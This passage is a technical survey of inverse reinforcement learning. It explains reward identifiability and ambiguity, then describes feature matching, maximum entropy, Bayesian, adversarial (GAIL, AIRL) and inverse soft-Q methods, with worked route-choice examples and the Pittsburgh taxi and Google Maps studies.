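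The same behaviour can fit many goals because a choice reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. A person may walk to the landing because it is pleasant or because of where it leads. A deadline can help separate the two. Only the immediate reward matters when one step is left, but the next state also matters when there are two. Comparing the person's choices at different times before the deadline therefore shows how much each part contributes.

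Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied this setting in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the task has a known length, the reward stays the same throughout, every action has only one possible outcome and the person always starts in the same place. Under the maximum entropy model, behaviour then reveals the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a shared constant. The layout of the task determines whether it also reveals the reward of each step. When the person can get from any step to any other and the task is long enough, the reward of each step can be identified if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop.

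A layout fails if, for example, the person has to move between the kitchen and the meeting room at every step. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 9 in the kitchen and a penalty of 10 in the meeting room cancel out over each round trip, since 9 − 0.9×10 = 0, so an observer cannot infer the bonus or the penalty from the person's movements. If the person can also wait in the kitchen, they can collect the bonus twice in a row, so it would show in their behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let it stay still.

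The result can fail when actions have random outcomes. If every action leads to a completely random next state, the mouse can't control where it goes, so even a strong liking for one corner of the maze doesn't affect its choices. Cao and colleagues showed that the result still holds in tasks with random outcomes if the available actions differ enough in where they lead.

### When the ambiguity matters

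Skalse and Abate show that for Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy demonstrators, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the original environment in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless there. For a perfect chooser, the rewards agree only on which policies are best, and only if the person uses every option tied for best. Such a person would take all three routes under an all-zero reward, so always taking B would rule that reward out. Without this assumption, the learner might adopt the all-zero reward and go wrong even in the original kitchen.

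A change in the available options can expose differences between rewards, as it does when someone locks route B, and so can a change in the discount factor. Suppose the learner has settled on the shaped reward in the table above, and the machine plans without discounting. Route A now totals −8 and route B −9, so the machine takes A, the wet route. Under the original reward, it would still take B, which totals −3, while A totals −4.

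Goals that fit the same behaviour can also predict different choices when the transition probabilities change. Suppose one crossing in ten on route A ends in a slip. The person may dislike walking on a wet floor, with a penalty of 2 minutes per crossing, or they may dislike slipping, with a penalty of 20 minutes per slip. The average penalty per crossing is 2 minutes in both cases, so the choices are identical. Then a caretaker spreads grit on the floor, which stays wet but now causes a slip only once in a hundred crossings. Someone who dislikes wet floors still counts route A as 4 minutes and takes B, while someone who dislikes slipping now counts A as 2.2 minutes and switches to it.

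Skalse and Abate prove that rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ greatly once the world changes even slightly. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the change in transition probabilities, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far as 1 apart in the new world. The same holds for a change of discount factor in any task where actions affect what happens next.

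In the slipping example, any reward that fits the person's behaviour still fits after adding a bonus of 1,000 for crossing safely and a penalty of 9,000 for slipping. With one slip in ten, the two average out to 0.9×1,000 − 0.1×9,000 = 0. If the slip rate falls to 9%, they average 910 − 810 = 100, which is enough to send the machine along route A whatever the person's real priorities are. This is a worst case, and a method that prefers small or simple rewards would avoid such an extreme one. But that preference comes from the method's designer, not from evidence in the person's behaviour.

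### Evidence that narrows the set

A change that exposes a wrong reward also lets the learner rule that reward out, if the learner can watch how the person responds. When someone locks route B, a person who takes C must consider a wet patch worse than a 3-minute delay. A person who takes A must consider it worse than a 1-minute delay but not as bad as a 3-minute one.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version for entropy-regularised choice. If the learner sees behaviour under the same reward in two environments with different discount factors or transition probabilities, it can usually recover the reward up to a constant. The environments must differ enough that no unwanted shaping term fits both. If they barely do, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward. Cao and colleagues note that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had already shown a related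 result for perfect choosers: with suitably chosen environments, a learner can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant.

Locking doors at random is a slow way to learn, so it helps to choose which evidence to collect. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of reward weights that still fit the evidence. In the cups example, with t and p as the axes of a graph, one eighth of all directions fit a person who always takes B. After B is locked, about 5% still fit if the person takes C, and about 7% if they take A.

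Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback: choosing between two trajectories, correcting a trajectory and pressing an emergency stop. In a small test task, five demonstrations left less ambiguity than five pieces of any other single kind of feedback, because each demonstration implies that the person preferred it to every alternative. With unlimited feedback, choices between trajectories left the least ambiguity. In the cup example, one trip along B shows that the person prefers B to both A and C, while asking them to choose between A and C settles only that comparison. However, the learner can't work out whether the person prefers A or C from trips along B, no matter how many it observes.

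Their algorithm first picks environments that rule out different sets of rewards, then picks informative feedback that takes little effort to give within each. In environments not used for teaching, the resulting rewards led to better behaviour than rewards taught with the same budget spread evenly. A teacher who already knows the true reward selects this evidence. A learner that has to choose its own questions doesn't know the true reward, but it can still do well in simple cases. If it knows that a person would walk between 1 and 100 extra minutes to avoid a wet patch, it can ask whether they would walk 50, and halve the remaining range with each answer. Seven consistent answers narrow the range to less than a minute.

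### Adding language to demonstrations

People can also say what matters to them. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2026), in *Masked IRL*, combined spoken-style instructions with demonstrations for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A curved path around the laptop might mean that the demonstrator wants to protect the laptop, stay close to the person or move in curves. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" points to the first explanation.

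The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, mostly positions and orientations. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward model if its output changes. This penalty is weighted and added to the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations. A simpler method sets the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a single mistake by the language model then removes information the robot needs.

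If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between its start and end points. If the demonstrated path bends away from a table, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the table".

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues tested preferences built from five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. A standard method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach accuracy similar to the full method's. In a separate test with vague instructions, the language model's rewrites included the right one 76.4% of the time. Rewriting raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. With the vague instructions, the full method picked the better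 of two trajectories 21.4% more often than the standard method on preferences not seen in training.

Two experts guided a real robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences to test the method. Following the learned preferences lost 44.8% less reward than with the standard method, and 59.4% less when the researchers supplied perfect relevance marks. The method therefore keeps much of its benefit despite the language model's mistakes.

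However, the preferences in the simulation were simpler than the one in the kitchen. For each feature, the simulated person wanted more, wanted less or did not care, and all the features that mattered had weights of the same size. The learner had to infer which features mattered and in which direction, but not whether avoiding one was worth 1.1 minutes or 100.

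## Methods for picking a reward that fits the demonstrations

To work out how many minutes a wet patch is worth, a learner needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Researchers have built such rules on feature matching, maximum entropy and Bayesian inference. Most of these algorithms run the same loop, which Arora and Doshi set out as a template. The learner guesses a reward, predicts how someone with that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess, repeating this until the prediction is close enough to the demonstrations. In a large task, predicting the behaviour in every round takes most of the computing time.

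### Matching the demonstrator's totals

In Abbeel and Ng's method, apprenticeship learning, the apprentice tries to do as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, without necessarily learning what those standards are. It compares feature totals, the average discounted amount of each feature that a policy collects in one run. The person with the cups has totals of 3.0 minutes and 0.2 wet patches.

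The simpler of their two versions, the projection method, works like this:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Subtract these from the demonstrator's totals and use the differences as weights. A feature that the demonstrator collects more of gets a positive weight, and a feature that the demonstrator collects less of gets a negative one.
3. Find the best policy for these weights and compute its totals.
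4. Mix the new policy with the existing ones, in the proportion that brings the average totals closest to the demonstrator's. The machine draws one policy from the mix at the start of each run.
5. Go back to step 2 with the totals of the mix, and stop when the remaining distance is small enough.

If the first policy is to take route C every time, two rounds are enough to come close to the person.

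| Round | Weight per minute | Weight per wet patch | Best route | Mix of A, B and C | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.01 |
| 1 | −2.00 | +0.20 | A | 62%, 0%, 38% | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.14 | −0.42 | B | 19%, 69%, 12% | 0.04 |

The final mix averages 3.04 minutes and 0.19 wet patches. Two policies with the same totals have the same value under any weights, including the true ones, so the mix, whose totals nearly match the person's, must perform about as well as the person. Under the invented weights of −1 and −2, the person averages −3.40 a trip and the mix −3.42. For any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the two averages differ by at most 0.04, the remaining distance between their totals.

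The weights don't reliably show what the person wants. In round 1, the method rewards wet patches only because always taking C crosses fewer of them than the person does. A third round would again start with a small positive weight on wet patches. Abbeel and Ng say that the method may not recover the true reward and that the guarantee depends only on the totals.

The mix also repeats the person's occasional trips along C. A designer can instead look through the policies the method found and choose one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies does as well as the demonstrator, apart from the small remaining distance. Under the invented weights, always taking B scores −3, which is better than the person's own average.

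Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where ε is the shortfall the designer will accept and δ is the chance of missing it. For two features, a single decision, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1,753 trips, so ten trips carry no useful guarantee. But the number of states does not appear in the formula. A bigger building needs no more demonstrations, as long as the same few features still describe what the person cares about.

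In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features and moves that failed 30% of the time, the method approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while direct copying needed far more. In a second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method imitated all five. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for a careful driver and +0.23 for a driver who tried to hit other cars. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else, it gave that lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions only 0.01. These weights make sense, although the theory does not guarantee that they will.

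### Beating the alternatives by a margin

Another way to settle on one reward is to require that the demonstrated behaviour scores well above the alternatives. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already did this by choosing the reward with the largest total gap between the best action and the next best. The all-zero reward is not chosen because it leaves no gap. Abbeel and Ng's other version finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by as much as possible.

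*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires the demonstration to earn more reward than any rival path, by a gap that grows with how much the rival differs from the demonstration. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero. For each demonstration, it adds a bonus to the current reward for every departure from what the demonstrator did, then plans the best path under that total to find the strongest rival. It shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstration and away from those of the rival, shrinks all the weights slightly, and repeats.

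The main attraction is that the planning step can use any existing fast route planner. Ratliff and colleagues gave their system example paths on one part of a map and tested it on another. The system planned routes along roads when the examples had kept to the road, and stealthy routes when the examples had kept out of sight.

The method works less well when people are inconsistent. No reward can make A, B and C each better than the other two, so the recorded route cannot score best on all ten trips. The method therefore allows shortfalls, called slack, and keeps them small on average where possible. Suppose the recorded route must score at least 1 more than any other route. With a light penalty on large weights, the best solution is −0.5 per minute and −1.5 per wet patch. A wet patch then counts as much as 3 minutes, and A and C both score exactly 1 less than B, although the person took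 A twice as often as C.

The weights would be the same if the person took B every time, or took C on three trips and never took A. Any record in which B makes up more than half the trips gives these weights. The margin favours the most common route and ignores what the other trips show about how strong the person's preferences are. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same problem occurs when the demonstrator behaves perfectly but the model leaves out something the demonstrator cared about.

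### Maximum entropy

Feature matching works even when people behave inconsistently, but many different behaviours can match the same features, and the method gives no way to choose among them. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a hypothetical driver whose trips in one month include 136.3 miles of interstate highway and 12 bridges. A model could match both totals by avoiding highways and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that one.

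Their solution was to take the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among all those that match the totals. It spreads the probability as evenly as the totals allow, so it contains no preference for particular streets beyond what the totals require. When every action has a certain outcome, this distribution is

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely.

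The weights that produce this distribution are also the ones that make the recorded paths most probable. To find them, the learner computes how fast the log probability of the recordings rises as it increases each weight. The answer for each feature is simply

observed total − expected total

where the expected total is the average under the current model. If the model crosses more wet patches than the person does, the weight on wet patches goes down. For tasks with certain outcomes, the log probability has a single peak, so small steps in this direction lead to the best fit from any starting point. With steps equal to the difference itself, the cups example begins like this:

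| | Weight per minute | Weight per wet patch | Expected minutes | Expected wet patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| After one step | −0.33 | −0.13 | 2.93 | 0.45 |
| After two steps | −0.26 | −0.38 | 3.12 | 0.36 |
| At the best fit | −0.973 | −2.226 | 3.00 | 0.20 |

In this small case, we can also calculate the best fit directly from the gaps between the routes' rewards. B's reward is log 7 higher than C's and log 3.5 higher than A's. B is two minutes shorter than C, so each extra minute lowers the reward by half of log 7, or 0.973. A is a minute shorter than B but has a wet patch, so the patch must lower the reward by log 3.5 more than a minute does, or 2.226. This is about 2.3 times the effect of a minute, so this person would walk about 2.3 extra minutes to avoid a wet patch.

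The model reproduces the person's 20%, 70% and 10% exactly, but this is not evidence that the model is right, because two weights can reproduce any set of three probabilities as long as none is zero. The estimated value of a patch is also sensitive to single trips. If the person had taken C instead of B once more, the estimate would be 3.0 minutes.

The estimate also depends on which alternatives are listed. Suppose the building has a fourth route, D, which is dry and takes 4 minutes, and which the person never used. Now many distributions match the totals. The one with the highest entropy gives A 20%, B 63%, C 3% and D 14%, and it puts the value of a wet patch at 1.8 minutes, even though the recordings haven't changed. The model matches the totals by giving probability to a route the person never took, because neither feature explains why they would prefer C to D.

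### Counting paths without listing them

The learner needs the expected totals in every round, but a road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the totals in two passes.

The backward pass gives each junction a number, starting with 1 at the destination. The learner calculates a weight for each road by multiplying the number at the road's end by exp(reward of the road). A junction's number is the sum of the weights of all the roads out of it, and the learner works back in this way to the start. The probability of taking a road from a junction is the road's weight divided by the junction's number.

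The forward pass places a probability of 1 at the start and splits it among the roads at each fork according to these choice probabilities. The total probability that flows along each road is the expected number of times the driver uses it. Multiplying this number by the road's features and summing over all roads gives the expected feature totals. A trip with 20 forks in a row and two roads at each has more than a million possible routes, but each pass handles only 40 roads. Networks with loops need a limit on trip length.

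A driver's choice of three roads from home to the station illustrates how the passes work and why the model scores whole paths rather than single actions. All three roads take equally long and have a total reward of −2. One is separate from the start, while the other two share a first stretch, with a reward of −1, and then fork. In the backward pass, the fork gets exp(−1) + exp(−1) = 0.736. The shared stretch gets exp(−1) × 0.736 = 0.271, and the separate road gets exp(−2) = 0.135. The driver therefore heads for the fork two times in three, and each road gets a third of the trips, like the three doors in the earlier corridor example.

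An action-based model, such as the Boltzmann model with β = 1, again predicts that half the trips take the road that branches off on its own. On the way back, all three roads leave the station separately, and the same model predicts a third of the trips for each. Its prediction for a road therefore changes with the direction of travel, even though the driver's preferences stay the same.

If we make the separate road slower, with a reward of −2.5, the action-based model still gives it 38% of the trips and the two better roads 31% each, so the worst road is the most likely. The maximum entropy model gives the worst road 23% and the others 38% each. Ziebart and colleagues call this fault of action-based models label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences of words.

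### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on what they believed was the largest IRL problem at the time. GPS devices recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. The researchers divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of them as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

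Each model received the start and end of a test trip and had to predict the route.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, best route under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

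The 78.79% is the average share of a route's distance that the model got right. It got nearly all of the distance right on only about half of the routes. Learning the drivers' preferences clearly worked better than assuming that they want the fastest route, but the action-based and path-based models differed by only about one percentage point. They differed more in the probability they gave to the route a driver actually took, which on a typical trip was nearly three times as high under maximum entropy.

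In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. They also trained on 80% of the trips this time, so the new features may not account for the whole improvement.

That study also compared its method with copying. One simple imitator counted what drivers had done at each intersection on the way to a similar destination, and it matched at most 62.5% of the distance. For most pairs of intersection and destination, it had few or no earlier trips to count. The learned reward applies even to combinations of road and destination that don't appear in the recorded trips. Later systems, trained on millions of trips, rely on the same advantage.

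### Random outcomes and the soft Bellman equation

The 2008 model works best when each action has only one possible outcome, as turning into a road does. When outcomes are random, it multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of each outcome, so it overestimates people's willingness to gamble. Suppose one route always has a reward of −2, and another has a reward of 0 or −4 with equal chances, so both average −2. Because exp(−2) is 0.135, while the average of exp(0) and exp(−4) is 0.509, the model predicts that a person will take the second route 79% of the time. If the person chooses each route half the time, the learner will wrongly infer that they dislike something about the second one.

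*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that when outcomes are random, earlier algorithms for this model compute only an approximate direction for improving the weights, which worsens the reward they learn. The paper gives a version of the two passes that computes the direction exactly.

To remove the taste for gambling, Ziebart and colleagues changed the model in 2010. Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's choices and leaves out the randomness of the world. The solution satisfies a pair of equations, together called the soft Bellman equation:

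Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The sum runs over the actions available in s, and the probability of an action is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning methods, has the same first line but sets V(s) to the highest Q(s, a). When there is more than one action, the soft V(s) is always higher than this maximum, by at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions, and the two agree as α shrinks to zero. In the gambling example, both routes now have a Q of −2, so the model gives each a probability of 50%.

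If outcomes are certain, α = 1 and there is no discounting, then V(s) is the logarithm of the number that the backward pass computes for s. The fitting procedure stays the same. Using the current weights, the learner solves the soft Bellman equation, computes the expected totals in a forward pass, and then moves the weights by the difference between the observed and expected totals.

### The same equations in economics

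Economists had reached these equations two decades earlier from a different assumption. In Rust's model of bus engine replacement, every action a carries an extra reward ε(a), known as a taste shock, each time the decision-maker faces a choice. The decision-maker sees these shocks, which the observer cannot, and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), without randomising or placing any value on entropy.

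Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale σ and an average of zero. The probability that action a comes out on top is then exactly

exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

which is the softmax rule that IRL researchers use, with σ in place of α. Before the shocks arrive, the person can expect the best option to be worth σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), because having more options gives more chances of a good shock. Putting this value into the first line of the soft Bellman equation gives Rust's model. The entropy bonus in one field equals the average benefit, in the other, of picking an action whose shock happens to be good.

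The fitting procedures also match. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm tries different sets of weights in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation for each set in an inner loop. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a method that avoids most of this repeated computation. It first estimates the choice probabilities from how often people took each action, then uses them to compute the long-run totals once, before the search for weights begins. This is much faster, but any noise in the estimated probabilities carries over into the weights.

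The mathematics is the same in both fields, but as Rawat and Rust stress, economists attribute the randomness in behaviour to reasons the observer missed, while IRL researchers treat it as a preference for mixing actions or, in the Bayesian methods, as mistakes. We cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right, but the choice between them affects what a helpful machine should do.

Under the fitted weights for the cups, a machine that always takes B would save the person the equivalent of 0.46 minutes a trip on average if their trips along A and C were mistakes. If they had a good reason each time, such as being late, the machine would leave them worse off by the equivalent of 0.37 minutes a trip than if they chose for themselves.

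The economic reading also has weaknesses. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists chose the Gumbel distribution largely because it keeps the formulas simple. The standard model also draws new shocks for every decision, so it cannot represent a reason that persists across decisions, as when someone runs late all week and hurries on every trip.

### Bayesian inference over rewards

Maximum entropy returns one set of weights, with no indication of how far to trust it. Bayesian IRL keeps every candidate reward and gives each a probability. The approach dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined three ingredients. The prior is the probability of each reward before the learner sees any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if that reward is the true one. The posterior is the probability of the reward afterwards,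 which by Bayes' rule is

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann model, multiplying together the probabilities of the separate actions.

Suppose the learner is given β = 1 and a weight of −1 for each minute. It assigns equal probability to two possible weights for a wet patch, −1.5 and −4.

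| Cost of a wet patch | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 57.4% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 84.4% | 11.4% |

If the learner now sees one trip along A, the probability that the penalty for a patch is 4 becomes 4.2 / (4.2 + 34.8), or about 11%. If it sees one trip along B instead, the probability becomes 84.4 / (84.4 + 57.4), or about 60%. A trip along A is much more informative because someone who strongly dislikes wet floors would rarely take it, while both kinds of person usually take B. A trip along C also gives about 60%, since the learner already knows how much the extra two minutes matter.

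After all ten trips, the probability of the higher cost is 24%. The seven trips along B and the one along C raise this probability, but the two along A lower it more. The order of the trips doesn't affect the result.

The learner can act without settling on either answer. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. Here, the average penalty for a patch is 0.24×4 + 0.76×1.5 = 2.1 minutes. If someone locks route B, the total penalty is 4.1 minutes for route A and 5 for route C, so the machine should take A. There is a 24% chance that A is worse than C by 1 minute, and a 76% chance that it is better by 1.5 minutes.

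A designer can also use the posterior to put more weight on avoiding bad outcomes than on average performance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes apprentices that follow a risk-averse rule, and learners that choose the starting point for the next demonstration that would most reduce their uncertainty.

The designer can use the prior to encode what they already know. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at low and high values when a task has a few goals and many unimportant states. The likelihood counts against the all-zero reward. Under that reward, each route has a probability of one third, which makes the ten trips about 19 times less probable than they are under the maximum entropy weights. The all-zero reward remains possible, but it would be the most probable reward only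 if the prior strongly favoured it.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method estimated the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less reward relative to the best policy.

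Ramachandran and Amir also showed that their method includes Ng and Russell's as a special case. If the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, the older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards close to zero. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this result to most IRL algorithms of the time. A preference for large margins or small weights is therefore also an assumption about what people are likely to want. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average reward under the posterior to the most probable one, because the posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest may contain only a small share of the probability.

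With two candidate rewards, the calculation can be done by hand. A real task has infinitely many candidates, and apart from a few special cases no formula gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward and its optimal policy, then repeatedly proposes a small change to the reward. If the old policy is no longer optimal, a few steps of planning are usually enough to find one that is. The algorithm always accepts a change that makes the reward more probable. If the new reward is less probable, it accepts the change only some of the time, for example half the time when the new reward is half as probable as the old one. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each region of possible rewards in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior average.

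The repeated planning makes this slow in large tasks. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler whose steps need much less computation and can also use the slope of the posterior to move toward more probable rewards. It scales better than PolicyWalk and works when states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling.

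## Fitting rewards in large problems, from road networks to language models

Most of the methods described so far solve the whole planning problem again each time they adjust the reward. Rawat and Rust estimate that one pass through the Bellman equation takes about |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 4 actions, that is 4 million operations for 1,000 states and 4 trillion for a million states, and a single plan can take many passes. Road networks need less computation than this because each junction leads to only a few others. Robots need more, since an arm with seven joints, each in one of 100 positions, has 10¹⁴ states. Nobody has a table of the transition probabilities for such an arm, either.

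Researchers have found several ways to avoid the repeated planning. Some of them give up the reward and return only a policy.

### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner should infer a reward if it only has to act like the demonstrator. They worked with a policy's occupancy, which is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. They proved that if IRL can choose any reward, with no preference for simple ones, planning with the reward it finds gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy. A learner can therefore try to match the occupancy directly, without inferring a reward.

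An exact match is a bad target when there are few recordings, because it would forbid every action that the demonstrator happened not to take on camera. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, uses a softer test. It trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the training loop:

1. Let the current policy act, and record what it does.
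2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates these recordings from the demonstrations better.
3. Adjust the policy slightly so that it does more of what the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's behaviour.
4. Repeat.

Each round makes one small improvement to the policy, whereas classical IRL would compute a complete plan. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it has to practise in the real environment or a simulator.

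To follow one round with the cups, suppose the learner starts by taking each route a third of the time. For each route, the best possible discriminator gives the probability D that a trip came from the person. D is the person's share of trips on that route divided by the sum of the person's and the learner's shares. GAIL then scores the route as −log(1 − D).

| Route | Person's share | Learner's share | D | Score |
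|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| B | 70% | 33% | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| C | 10% | 33% | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The scores change as the learner shifts towards B. Once it takes the routes in the same proportions as the person, D is 0.5 and the score is 0.69 for every route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a discriminator that gives 0.5 everywhere is no use as a reward. GAIL returns only a policy, and if someone now locked route B, the final scores would not help the machine choose between A and C.

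Ho and Ermon's method is still a good way to get a policy. On simulated physical control tasks, it beat its competitors by a wide margin. It also has an advantage over Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which Ho and Ermon show to be a related method with a much more restricted test of whether the learner matches the demonstrator. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters to the demonstrator, feature matching can't detect that the learner differs on it, whereas a neural network may find the difference in the raw state.

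### Reading a reward off the discriminator

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that the reward survives training. Their method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, uses the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the learner knows, and f is the part that it trains. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π(a|s). So f ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. For the cups, f is −1.61 for A, −0.36 for B and −2.30 for C. The gaps between these numbers are the same as in the maximum entropy fit, so the machine would know to take A if someone locked route B.

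This f measures how much better an action is than the demonstrator's average prospects in that state. In a task with several steps, it therefore includes the value of wherever the action led in the original layout, and it still favours the old moves if the layout changes. Fu and colleagues found cases in which f only encouraged the learner to copy the demonstrator, even though copying no longer worked.

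They therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. They can account for the value of future states, so g can represent the immediate reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the value of each state plus a constant, under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action from a given state must always lead to the same next state, and the layout must not allow rewards in different states to cancel out. The layout meets this last condition, for example, if the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is.

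AIRL therefore returns a usable reward, but only by assuming that people care about where they are and not about what they do there. A taxi driver's dislike of left turns would not fit this assumption unless the designer made the turn part of the state. Fu and colleagues justified the restriction by proving that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right behaviour under every possible change in the transition probabilities.

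In the original AIRL experiments, the method imitated about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same between training and use. When the environment changed, rewards from AIRL still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while GAIL failed. The demonstrations came from trained policies rather than people.

### One function instead of two

*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the planning loop without a discriminator. It fits a single soft Q function to the demonstrations. A soft Q already determines the policy, through the softmax formula, so there is no separate policy to train. It also determines the reward, because the soft Bellman equation works backwards:

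R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

In the earlier corridor, which has one door on the left and two on the right, turning right has a soft Q of 1.69 and leads to a place worth 1.69, so the reward for the turn is 0. Each door has a soft Q of 1 with nothing after it, so its reward is 1, and both results match the rewards we started from.

But the demonstrations don't determine Q completely. If we add 5 to the soft Q of both right-hand doors, the person still chooses between them equally. The place where they stand is now worth 6.69, so the equation gives turning right a reward of −5 and each of the two doors a reward of 6. The policy is the same, so this is potential shaping again. Inverse soft-Q learning returns a policy and a reward that explains it in the original environment, but it has no equivalent of AIRL's g to separate the reward from the shaping.

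### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that a navigation service needs the reward itself. Every destination creates a slightly different task, so a table of the policy would need an entry for each combination of road, turn and destination. Each road's reward stays the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can compute the rewards once, store them and have an ordinary route-finding program add them up for each request. Barnes and colleagues therefore rejected GAIL and inverse soft-Q learning and kept the planning step, but greatly reduced the computation it required.

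Their road network has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, compared with just over 300,000 in the 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The data came from two weeks of trips by people using navigation, with identifying details removed. The researchers dropped trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and trained on 110 million of the remaining trips. An average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 stretches of road.

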